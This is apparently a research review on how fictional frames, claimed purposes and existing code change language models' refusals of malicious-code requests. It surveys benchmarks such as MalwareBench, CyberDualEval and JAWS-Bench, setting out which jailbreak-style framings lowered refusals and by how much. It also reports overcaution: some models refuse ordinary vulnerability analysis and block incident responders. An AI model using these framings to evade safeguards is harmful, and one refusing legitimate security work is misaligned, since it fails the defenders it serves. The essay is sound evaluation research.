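They calculated this score at two places, over the words of the request and just before the answer begins. When a frame stopped a model from refusing, the score in the later layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only between 0.09 and 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused, the score just before the answer was between 0.26 and 0.30. The models apparently still detected that the request was harmful, but this had less influence by the time they began to answer. Missing cues are a poor explanation for the lost refusals, at least with these frames,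 because the harmful request was still stated openly.

This correlation could be a by-product of something else, so Chowdhury and colleagues also added the missing difference back into the model's internal state just before the answer, without changing the prompt. With the best settings, this restored refusal in every case. However, they chose those settings using the same requests they tested them on, so the 100% figure is probably too optimistic. A related adjustment, tested on a different set of requests, increased refusal of harmful requests but also raised refusal of harmless ones by 33.5 points in a Llama model and 87.4 points in a Gemma model, so it made those models more cautious in general instead of restoring their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

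The same experiments offer some support for the conflict explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into a role, a scenario and a set of instructions about the answer, then tested all eight combinations while keeping the request unchanged. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average across four models. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, while adding the role to both raised it by only 12.4. The large effect of the instructions would be expected if following instructions competes with refusing, but it does not prove that this is the mechanism, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete pathway.

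To test the training explanation, researchers would need to add framed examples to a model's safety training and measure how often it refuses requests in frames it has not seen. The nearest result for code comes from MOCHA, a test set in which users split a malicious task across a conversation. According to Young and Moody, training models on similar examples improved refusal by up to 32.4% on other adversarial test sets. This suggests that the range of examples in safety training matters, although training on any harmful examples might have made the models more cautious. No comparable result for fiction seems to exist.

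### Separating fiction from everything else in the frame

If a model refuses a plain request but complies when the request is part of a story, fiction is only one possible cause. The story also makes the prompt longer, changes its wording and perhaps hides the purpose of the program, and any of these could have the same effect without fiction.

Such differences can matter a great deal. In MalwareBench, the twelve models refused 66.70% of the detailed plain requests but only 47.49% of the broad ones. This 19-point gap, which involves no frame, is more than twice the average change in the invented scenario. Explicitness matters too. CIRCLE, a 2025 test set for models that run their own code, includes both openly malicious and plausibly innocent wordings of its requests. Young and Moody report that models refused the innocent wordings much less often.

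Even careful experiments can change several things at once. In Chowdhury and colleagues' broadest comparison, refusal rates were 41.0% to 99.4% for plain requests and 0% to 10.4% for framed ones. For three of the four models, however, the plain prompts also included a standard opening instruction that the framed prompts lacked. Their test of the eight combinations avoids this problem, so it is better evidence. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write misleading arguments, found very different refusal rates across seven framings. The paper acknowledges that the framings change the role, format, target and stated intent together, so the effect cannot be attributed to any one of these.

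A matched control would add the same amount of text without the fiction. For the thermostat program from the polar station, one prompt would place the request in a chapter of a novel about the station. The control would place it, word for word, in a maintenance report about a real station, with the same length, names and technical detail. The difference in refusal rates between the report and the plain request would measure the effect of the added text, and the difference between the novel and the report would measure the effect of fiction.

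In a real test, the request would be harmful. If a model refused 70% of plain requests, 58% of those in reports and 55% of those in novels, the usual comparison between plain requests and those in novels would show a fall of 15 points. Fiction would account for only 3 of those points, the difference between reports and novels.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the final request the same across conditions and varies only the earlier messages. One condition begins with a harmless question on the same topic, to check whether simply having an earlier exchange changes the answer. The main experiment makes each of 60 requests ten times per condition to each of nine models.

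The plain and fictional versions of a request must also ask for the same output. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one feature of a request at a time. Refusal rose from 52% to 88% when requests to do something were reworded as questions about whether it was acceptable. An experiment that compares a plain request for a program with a fictional request for a scene about a programmer would therefore vary the task as well as the framing.

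That experiment also shows how hard it can be to match prompts. The researchers used a language model to rewrite 200 prompts, and it refused to rewrite 40 of them. If those 40 are the most harmful, the test leaves out the most important cases. Rewrites that changed more than the intended feature were also unusable, which left only 13 pairs for measuring the effect of the stated goal. People may have to write the stories and reports instead, and they would need several of each, because a single story might work because of its particular wording.

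Harmless requests belong in the test too, in the same novels and reports, to catch false refusals.

Detecting a small effect would require a large test. Suppose fiction lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points and 15% of requests get a different outcome in the novel than in the report. Researchers would then need about 460 different requests for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, more than the 320 in MalwareBench.

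### Whether framed code is as complete

Models can refuse less often without producing more usable malicious code. In MalwareBench, every model that answered any invented-scenario prompts gave less complete answers to them than to plain requests. The average grade of the answers fell from 3.7 to 3.0, roughly the difference between well-developed code and a detailed description with brief, flawed code. But the models answered invented-scenario prompts more often, so if refusals count as 0, the average over all responses is almost the same, at 1.45 for plain requests and 1.41 for the invented scenario.

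The unknown judge matters less for this result, because the three judges' average grades for the twelve models' answers across all eleven transformations ranged from 2.6 to 3.4, all below the average of 3.7 for plain requests. A more serious problem is that the two averages cover different requests. The scenario average includes answers to requests that a model would have refused if asked plainly, and these requests may be harder to program. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that a model answered in both forms.

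Fiction can also change what counts as a good answer. A scene may only need to show part of a program on a character's screen, so code that would never run could satisfy the user. Chowdhury and colleagues showed their judge the original request and the answer, but not the full fictional frame, and instructed it not to excuse practical help just because a character provides it. For code, researchers could also extract the program from the story, run it in an isolated environment, and compare the result with that of a program the same model wrote without the story.

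## Experiments with claimed purposes, and refusals of legitimate work

Unlike a fictional story, a claimed purpose is a statement about the user, and if it is true, the right response may be different. For example, a company that hires a contractor to attack its own server wants the contractor to have a working attack. Refusing the real contractor would be a mistake, and so would believing an impostor, but the two conversations can be identical.

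Researchers who test claimed purposes are usually only posing as the student or contractor they describe. They can measure whether the claim changes the model's response, but whether that change is an error depends on who would send such a message in real life.

### How much a claim should count

Suppose 1% of requests for some security tool come from attackers, 40% of honest users explain their purpose, and 80% of attackers invent one. Among the requests that come with an explanation, the share from attackers is

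(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.02,

or 2%, twice the share among all requests. With these invented figures, a claim of good purpose is a reason for slightly more suspicion. If honest users and attackers made such claims equally often, a claim would carry no information at all. It should reassure a model only if honest users make it more often.

An identity check can shift the odds much further. If 80% of honest users pass the check and 2% of attackers do, only about 1 in 4,000 of those who pass are attackers. The real proportions are hard to measure because attackers don't identify themselves.

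### How CyberDualEval rates a request

The most detailed evidence on claimed purposes in security work comes from CyberDualEval, the test by Saebo and colleagues. Each of its 430 tasks concerns a flaw in a program. Most of the flaws come from two public collections of known vulnerabilities, and a few come from hacking competitions. A coding agent gets three separate requests per task, each in a fresh conversation:

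- **Analysis.** The agent receives the source code and must find and explain a flaw.
- **Demonstration.** The agent also receives a description of the flaw and must build the smallest input or procedure that proves it is real.
- **Exploit.** The agent must use the flaw to reach an attacker's goal, such as running commands on a server.

Saebo and colleagues count every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Demonstrations vary, so three security experts rated each one by how much work would remain before someone could use it in a real attack. A level 1 demonstration only shows that the flaw exists, for example by causing a crash. Level 2 gives an attacker limited control. Level 3 gives a dangerous capability that still needs adapting, and level 4 already does the damage or would after a trivial change, such as a different file name. For their main results, they treat levels 1 and 2 as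 safe, which gives 587 safe requests (430 analyses and 157 demonstrations) and 703 risky ones (273 demonstrations and 430 exploits).

The experts' agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works from the observed and expected disagreement, *Dₒ* and *Dₑ*:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615 (95% confidence interval 0.560 to 0.665), using the version for ordered scales, which counts a gap between levels 1 and 4 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions. Pairs of experts chose the same level in 52.5% of comparisons and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky in 82.4%. The rating page let experts look at a model's suggested score before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. Taking the majority of three ratings helps, but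 some borderline demonstrations could easily have been classified the other way.

A second experiment gives the scale better support. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits, with and without a working demonstration. With a level 4 demonstration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded on 26, up from 21. With a level 3 demonstration, DeepSeek succeeded on 17 of 24 tasks, up from 14, and MiMo on 18, up from 11. A level 4 demonstration is already nearly an exploit, so the level 4 result is close to true by definition, and the level 3 result is more informative. Saebo and colleagues report that demonstrations become much more helpful between levels 2 and 3, which is where they set their cutoff.

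### What the ten models refused

Five of the seven closed models refused every demonstration and every exploit: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. They therefore refused all 703 risky requests, but also all 157 low-risk demonstrations. Including the analyses they refused, they turned down 28% to 62% of safe requests, depending on the model.

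The models at the two ends of that range differ greatly in how often they refuse to read code for flaws and explain them, which is about the most ordinary security work there is. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of these analysis requests, so almost all its false refusals were of requests for demonstrations. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6% of the safe requests, which means it refused about 209 of the 430 analysis requests, or nearly half.

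The other two closed models helped with some demonstrations, but their refusals did a poor job of separating dangerous ones from safer ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 6 of the 157 low-risk demonstrations and 35 of the 273 high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the low-risk demonstrations (93.0%) than of the high-risk ones (75.8%). Of the open-weight models, GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten.

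Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a score they call refusal quality, the share of safe requests answered plus the share of risky requests refused, minus 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. A crude rule that accepts every analysis and refuses everything else would score

430/587 + 703/703 − 1 ≈ 0.733.

GPT-6 Astra came closest to this, at 0.724. A product can therefore do well on this score without being able to distinguish a harmless demonstration from a dangerous one.

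The share of false refusals also depends on where the experts draw the line between safe and unsafe requests. With the line Saebo and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of safe requests. That share would have been about 1% if only analyses counted as safe, and 51% if every demonstration did.

Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, 5,586 were blocks by the provider's filter or switches to another model. The models themselves declined only 28 times, so the results are very weak evidence about refusal training, though they are good evidence about how the products behave.

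The filters also acted at different points. For GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately. Opus 4.8 processed an average of almost 247,000 tokens, the short pieces of text in which models read and write, before a filter blocked it. In 12 cases that the test recorded as refusals, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working high-risk demonstration or exploit among its files. These cases were in effect compliances, because an attacker would have had what they asked for. There may have been more, because Saebo and colleagues could automatically check the results of only 211 of the 860 requests for demonstrations and exploits.

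### What changed when the user gave a reason

For a smaller experiment, Saebo and colleagues picked 50 of the tasks and put a short statement before each request. In it, the user said the work was for a course, for defending their team's software, for an authorised test of a client's system, or for a benchmark of the model. The paper reports results for five named models, though one passage gives the number as four. The 50 tasks contain 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

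| Model | Safe requests answered | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 with no reason, 27 for a course, up to 37 for the other reasons | all 77 throughout |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | no change for a course | 42 with no reason, 16 for a course, up to 39 for the other reasons |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | little change | little change |

The same statement about a course lowered refusal quality in both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, because Opus 5.5 became more cautious and gave less help with safe requests, while GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive and gave more help with risky ones.

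The change in GPT-5.6 Terra is unlikely to be due to chance. Its refusals of risky requests fell by 34 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points if the two conditions are treated as separate groups. Opus 5.5's rate of helping fell by 16 points, which is about as large as its margin of error, so that change is much less certain. Each model answered each request only once. Some requests concern the same flaw, which widens both margins, but comparing each request across the two conditions could narrow them.

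Two of the steady models could hardly have changed in one direction. GPT-6.1 Sol already refused every demonstration and exploit in the main test, so a reason could not have made it stricter on those. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash already helped with nearly everything, so a reason could hardly have made it more permissive. Opus 4.8 could have become stricter or more permissive.

Besides claiming a purpose, the benchmark statement urged the model to try hard, and the other three mentioned rules about the format of the answer. There was no control with neutral text of the same length. Filters produced almost all the refusals in the main test, so the changes may mostly reflect how a provider's filter reacts to certain words rather than the model's own judgement.

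It's also unclear how many of the changes were mistakes. The experts who rated the demonstrations were told to ignore any stated purpose, so a request's risk rating doesn't depend on who sends it. That is a sensible way to rate code, but a real student with an isolated practice server would have been entitled to much of the help that GPT-5.6 Terra gave. Saebo and colleagues call the statements of purpose realistic user contexts in the main text and jailbreaks in an appendix.

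### Earlier tests, and one outside code

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested the effect of plausible purposes on seven models from OpenAI and Google that run the code they write. The requests asked for programs that would use up the processor time, memory or disk space of the provider's machine. Sixty requests asked for this directly. Another 1,200 combined 60 other tasks with each of 20 introductions that gave an innocent workplace reason.

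The published refusal rates do not support Chua's conclusion that the innocent wording substantially weakens the models' defences, which Young and Moody repeat as a finding about refusal. The models refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of all requests, so there were few refusals for the wording to reduce. OpenAI's o4-mini, which refused most often, declined 7.4% of the requests with an innocent reason. Given its overall rate of 7.1%, it can have declined at most one of the 60 direct requests.

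The outcome of the code did change. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29.3% of the requests with an innocent reason ran past the time limit, compared with 6.7% of the direct ones, and the model completed 16.0%, compared with 25.0%. But the two groups contain different tasks, which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would have required sending the second 60 tasks without their introductions as well. Low refusal is also less alarming here than it would be for ransomware, because engineers run heavy workloads on purpose to test how a system performs.

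In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also focused on requests that developers might plausibly make, because they had found that newer defences easily stopped older attacks built on unrealistic settings such as fiction.

Outside coding, claimed purposes can have large effects. In one version of *DeflectBench*, the test of misleading arguments, the model was asked to coach students in recognising manipulation. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 37.6% of the direct requests and GPT-5.5 refused 32.8%, but neither refused more than 0.6% of the coaching requests. When the user instead mentioned running a political campaign, refusals rose to 85.2% for Claude and 100% for GPT-5.5. The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused almost nothing in any version.

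A stated purpose can raise or lower refusal rates, depending heavily on the purpose. The campaign result is clearer evidence of the purpose's effect than the coaching result, because the campaign version only adds a sentence to the direct request, while the coaching version also gives the model a role and asks for an example. The coaching answers were also not simply failures to refuse, since between 89.2% and 99.1% of them named the trick they were demonstrating, as a teacher would want. This kind of labeling offers less protection with code, because a password stealer works even with a warning at the top.

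### Measuring false refusal

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) proposed a false refusal rate for security work in *CyberSecEval 2*. It is the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. To measure it, they wrote prompts that could sound malicious but show no malicious intent. The paper plots each model's false refusals against its refusals of requests for help with attacks.

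Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, but CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. It also had the highest published refusal rate for plain requests in MalwareBench. The two test sets differ, but their results together suggest that much of the model's apparent caution was a general tendency to refuse security topics.

Bhatt and colleagues picked borderline prompts that a model was likely to misread, so ordinary programmers probably meet false refusals much less often than the rate on these prompts. The rate is more useful for comparing models, or for comparing one model with and without a claimed purpose, than for estimating everyday refusals.

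*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper about requests disguised in encoded text, shows why a test needs legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful encoded requests. It may have decoded the text and recognised the harm, or it may have refused everything encoded, and only testing it with harmless encoded requests can distinguish the two. The researchers admit that their software left out the plain baseline for its first weeks, and that several faults in the software made models look safer than they were.

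An experiment on claimed purposes has the same problem and needs four refusal rates, for harmful and harmless requests with and without the claim. Suppose a claim of authorised testing lowers refusal of harmful requests from 90% to 70%. If refusal of harmless requests stays at 40%, refusal quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If refusal of harmless requests drops to 10%, refusal quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A paper that reported only the harmful requests would show the same 20-point drop in both cases.

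A single combined error rate can be just as misleading. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports one for XSTest, a general test with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The formula weights the error rates on harmless and harmful prompts by their shares of the 450 prompts. A model that answers everything would get an error of 44%, and so would a model that refuses every harmful prompt and 80% of the harmless ones.

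Refusals should also be identified by the same rule for both kinds of request. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests coding agents on attack and defence tasks, counts a refusal in its attack benchmark only if the agent failed and the run ended in a refusal phrase or met a content filter. In its defence benchmark, any refusal phrase or filter event during the run counts, even if the agent later gets the answer. An agent that behaved identically in both could therefore show more refusals on defence. The paper sensibly treats the defence figure as background information, and subtracting one rate from the other would be misleading.

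### The refusals met by Hugging Face's defenders

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that its defenders met refusals while investigating the July 2026 attack. The team first sent its logs to leading models through commercial services. The analysis meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

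The account describes blocks by providers, so it may be as weak as evidence of the models' own judgement as the CyberDualEval results are. The identity of the models is less certain. Fortune (2026) refers to one unnamed model from a leading American company, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) to several unnamed models. The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. The reports all draw on the same disclosure, which the technology news site The Stack dates to 16 July, so they provide little independent confirmation of one another.

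The team's requests also differed from most test prompts because they asked a model to read attack code that someone had used against the team, not to write new attack code. CyberDualEval would class this as analysis, but the prompts contained far more alarming material. A filter that reacts to attack commands will do worst on this kind of work, and a sentence about the user's good intentions may not help.

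One incident isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate, but this one shows that false refusals can affect experts in the middle of an emergency. The refusals did less harm here than some of the coverage implies. Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to switch models, and switching kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials referenced in it, inside the company. A hospital or a small business might not have been able to switch.

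### Strict refusal or verified access

The argument for strict refusal is that anyone can claim to be a tester. If a model gives working exploits to users who make that claim, attackers will make it too. A mistake can also do a lot of damage. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, argues that a model able to act on vulnerabilities is much more dangerous than one that can only discover them. The CyberDualEval experiment with ready-made demonstrations supports his argument, since a high-risk demonstration brought both models closer to a working attack.

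Critics reply that refusals restrict only people who follow the rules. Randolph Barr, a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, notes that the attacking agent in the Hugging Face case had no usage restrictions, while the defenders did. The case is a weak example, though, because the attack came from OpenAI's own agents, which stricter or looser rules for the public would not have affected.

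CyberDualEval provides better evidence for the critics. The three open-weight models, which attackers can use too, completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. Refusal by closed models is still useful, though, because a closed model without restrictions might well be a stronger tool than anything an attacker can download. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it answered, while the open-weight models succeeded on 62% to 68% of all safe requests. These figures are not directly comparable, because Opus 5.5 or its filter refused some of the requests.

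Some developers now offer verified access, which checks the person instead of relying on a typed claim. This addresses the main weakness of claimed purposes and lets a provider help a contractor with an exploit that it would refuse to help a stranger with. But students and independent researchers may struggle to prove who they are, attackers can steal a verified account, and applying takes time that a team under attack doesn't have. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an attack, and it makes sense to get verified in advance too.

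Models can reasonably refuse unverified users who ask for working exploits or high-risk demonstrations, because anyone can claim a legitimate purpose and the help is valuable to an attacker. Even *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion article prompted by the Hugging Face case, accepts that models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts. Refusing to find and explain flaws is much harder to defend. GPT-6 Astra refused every risky request in CyberDualEval but answered all but five of the 430 requests for analysis, so Opus 5.5's refusals of analysis were not necessary to stop exploits.

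Low-risk demonstrations are the hard case. Defenders need them to check that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but no model in the test distinguished them well from dangerous ones. The experts themselves disagreed on the classification in more than one in six comparisons. Until someone can classify these demonstrations more reliably, vetting the user is probably a better basis for deciding whether to help than the wording of the request or the user's stated reason.

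## Requests that start from existing code, in chat and in coding agents

A user who pastes in an unfinished program can keep the request very short, because the code already shows most of what the program will do. To refuse, the model has to notice the harmful purpose in the code. Researchers have tested this with requests to complete or translate malicious code, and with coding agents that work inside malicious projects, but there is much less evidence on requests to repair such code.

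### Completing and translating malicious code

Besides its text requests, RMCBench includes 191 requests that start from malicious code found on GitHub. In 100, the model must complete a program, and in the other 91 it must translate one into another programming language. Chen and colleagues found that eleven models refused, on average, 40.36% of the text requests but only 11.52% of the requests that started from code (15.36% of the completions and 7.29% of the translations).

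The 40.36% figure covers several kinds of text request, including some with jailbreak prompts. The table shows refusal rates only for the kinds without jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Explicit text | Reworded text | Completion | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 88.8% | 69.6% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 81.3% | 44.1% | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.3% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 13.2% |
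| MPT 7B | 75.0% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 43.1% | 23.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 35.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.8% | 18.6% | 7.0% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 22.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 23.8% | 8.8% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.3% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Average | 60.8% | 28.4% | 15.4% | 7.3% |

Every model refused both code tasks less often than the explicit text requests. The reworded requests are a fairer comparison, because an instruction to complete or translate a program doesn't need to mention harm either. The average refusal rate was 13 points lower for completion and 21 points lower for translation than for the reworded requests, though three of the eleven models refused completions somewhat more often.

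Even this smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of existing code, because the text and code requests involve different programs and ask for different amounts of help. For 80 of the completions, Chen and colleagues cut a piece averaging 3.8 lines out of a malicious file and added a comment describing what the missing lines did. For the other 20, they supplied only the opening of a function, which is close to an ordinary text request. Their judge counted any completion as compliance, even if the new lines were harmless on their own. That is reasonable because the finished program is harmful, but a few lines contribute much less than a whole program, and a translation gives the user a second version of a program they already have.

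Errors by the judge, GPT-4, probably don't explain the gap. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 269 responses by hand. GPT-4 recognised all 60 refusals in the sample and wrongly counted five other responses as refusals. However, the published check pools the text and code tasks, so it can't rule out that GPT-4 was more accurate on one than on the other.

Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding code takes more of a model's attention and leaves less for safety, and that longer inputs make this worse. Their evidence on length doesn't support the second claim. They group the prompts by length and give a percentage for each group, but the percentages for each task add up to 100, so they are shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates. If length had no effect and most prompts were short, most refusals would still come from short prompts. For translation, the paper also gives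 the share of prompts in two of the longer groups, so their refusal rates can be compared with the average. Prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the translations but 22% of the refusals, and those of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens made up 5% of the translations but almost 10% of the refusals. Models therefore refused these longer prompts nearly twice as often as the average translation prompt, although the groups contain few programs and the difference may be due to chance.

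In a repair request, the model must find the fault itself, often from an error message. Completion and translation requests are different, because in completion the user marks the gap, and in translation the program may already work.

### A single repair request

The closest measurement of single repair requests is a test of ability, *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). *PentestEval* tested how well nine models perform the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. In the exploit-generation stage, the model receives a description of a weakness, the target's address and the aim of the attack, and must write a script or command that carries out the attack. In the exploit-revision stage, it receives an earlier exploit and the resulting error message, and must fix the exploit so that it runs.

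The models refused 4 of 324 requests to generate an exploit (1.23%) and 2 of 324 requests to revise one (0.62%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet made three of the four refusals to generate an exploit and neither of the refusals to revise one. These counts cover only the first response to each request, not further rounds of revision.

The refusal rate for revision is half the rate for generation, but six refusals are far too few to establish a difference. If the true refusal rate were the same in both stages, each refusal would be equally likely to fall in either stage, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur about 69% of the time. Even if the models had refused no revisions, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would occur by chance one time in eight. Researchers would need about 3,800 independent runs per stage for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 1.23% to 0.62%. The 324 revision runs were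 also not fully independent, because nine models each received the same 36 faulty exploits.

The prompts for both stages also cast the model as an expert in penetration testing, which makes the effect of a repair request hard to measure. The models refused almost nothing in either stage, so a repair request could not noticeably lower the refusal rate. A useful test would start with plain requests that models often refuse, then ask them to repair the same programs. It would also state the aim of the attack in both prompts or in neither, since here only the generation prompt includes it.

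*PentestEval* shows that models can be far more willing to write exploits than able to. The models attempted nearly every exploit, but only 26% of those they generated achieved their aim. In the revision stage, they fixed about 60% of the faulty exploits within five attempts, but "fixed" meant only that the code ran without syntax errors.

### How much a repair rewrites

A model asked to fix one line can change much more. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures this by inserting known bugs into ordinary programs and comparing the model's edits with the smallest set of edits that would fix the bugs. Its precision score is roughly the share of the model's edits that were necessary. If a bug needs one changed line and the model changes five, precision is 20%.

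In the main test, which used one-line bugs, none of the nine models scored above 72% on precision, even though the prompt told them to change as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, scored 39.7%. On a harder set with longer bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, although GPT-5.5 produced more programs that passed their tests. Without the instruction to make minimal edits, precision fell for every model tried, and GPT-5.1-Codex dropped below 20%. Users who paste in an error message often give no such instruction.

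When models rewrite more code than a fix needs, they usually don't replace the whole program. The researchers found that, in fixes that passed the tests but contained unnecessary edits, 66.8% of these edits changed code that was already correct, while only 7.8% regenerated the whole solution. Access to tests and error messages helped models fix more bugs but didn't make their edits more precise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision with this feedback.

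The benchmark doesn't measure refusal, and models may edit malicious programs differently from the programs it tests. If they edit them the same way, a user who asks the model to correct one file path could also receive improvements to several other parts of the program. In the extreme case, the repair request amounts to asking for a new program, with the old one as its specification. Labeling both this and a one-line fix "compliance" would hide the difference, so researchers should compare the code before and after the repair and record what the model added.

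### Coding agents in empty and unfinished projects

A coding agent can find existing code by opening the files in its workspace, the folder it works in. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, used their test set JAWS-Bench to compare three kinds of workspace:

- **Empty.** The agent receives one of 182 explicit or reworded text requests from RMCBench and must write the program from nothing.
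- **Single-file.** The workspace contains one of RMCBench's 100 unfinished malicious programs, and the agent must fill the gap.
- **Multi-file.** The workspace contains a malicious project spread over several files, with the body of one function missing. A language model without the usual safeguards wrote these projects from the same text requests as in the empty workspace. Saha and colleagues kept 180 of them after code analysis, a malware scan and a manual check.

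The researchers ran seven models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and allowed up to 100 steps per task. A four-stage judge then checked whether the agent had accepted the task, whether the result was harmful, whether the code was free of syntax errors, and whether it ran to the end without an error. Each stage counted only results that had passed the previous ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the first two stages. On 100 outputs that the researchers also labelled, its verdicts differed from theirs in three cases, and in each of these either the model or the researchers had chosen "unclear".

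The published results for all three workspaces cover six models. The averages below weight those six equally.

| Workspace | Accepted | Harmful | No syntax errors | Ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56.2% | 54.3% | 49.6% | 28.1% |
| Single-file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Multi-file | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

Saha and colleagues report a higher average acceptance rate for the empty workspace, 60.5%, but that average seems to include the seventh model, Llama 3 8B. They conclude that agents refuse less often when there is existing code because they treat the task as ordinary code completion. The change was largest for GPT-4.1, which accepted 33.0% of tasks in the empty workspace, 98.0% in the single-file workspace and 96.7% in the multi-file one.

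But many of the text requests in the empty workspace use openly malicious words, and the unfinished projects largely lack such cues. Separating the explicit requests from the reworded ones changes the comparison. The next table gives the share of tasks that ended in harmful code.

| Model | Empty, explicit request | Empty, reworded request | Single-file | Multi-file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 49.0% | 88.0% | 90.6% |
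| OpenAI o1 | 18.8% | 64.7% | 53.0% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.8% | 92.2% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.3% | 71.6% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 57.5% | 91.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0% | 80.4% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Average | 40.2% | 74.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |

On average, a reworded request in an empty workspace led to harmful code about as often as an unfinished malicious project did. Existing code made harmful output more frequent for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B but not for the other four models. Most of the average rise between the empty and multi-file workspaces could therefore come from the removal of alarming words rather than the existing code.

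This comparison also has weaknesses. The figures for o1 in the empty workspace are inconsistent. Its results for the two kinds of request imply harmful code in 81 of the 182 tasks (44.5%), but the paper's main table gives 22.6%. Harmful output also depends on a model's skill, not just on whether it accepts the request. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 85.0% of the multi-file tasks but produced harmful code in only 45.0%. Saha and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the Llama and Mistral models to trouble editing the files, which seems plausible.

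GPT-4.1 accepted 51.0% of the reworded requests in the empty workspace, compared with 96.7% of the multi-file tasks. Because these are acceptance rates, the model's coding skill affects the comparison less. Existing code probably made this model less likely to refuse, though finishing one function is also a smaller task than writing a program. An experiment could separate these two effects by asking for the same missing function with and without the surrounding project.

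These models date from 2024 and 2025. CyberDualEval, Saebo and colleagues' test of attack and defence tasks, includes agents built on models from 2026. Its analysis tasks also begin with existing code, but that code is vulnerable software, so the results can't show how newer agents respond to unfinished malware.

### From acceptance to working code

The single-file tasks have the widest gap between acceptance and working code. Agents accepted 77.7% of them but produced harmful code that ran in only 4.3%. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted almost everything but produced running code in only 7% and 3% of tasks, respectively.

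Much of this gap came from errors in editing the code. In about half of the single-file runs, at least one attempt to replace text in the file failed, and in about 11% the problem lasted until the end of the run. Saha and colleagues also blame missing imports and partial edits that left the code inconsistent.

In the multi-file workspace, 31.3% of tasks ended in running code. Saha and colleagues credit the surrounding project, which shows the agent how the parts fit together. They may be right, but the multi-file programs may also have been easier to run. The single files came from GitHub, while a language model wrote the multi-file projects and was instructed to include standard material for building and running them.

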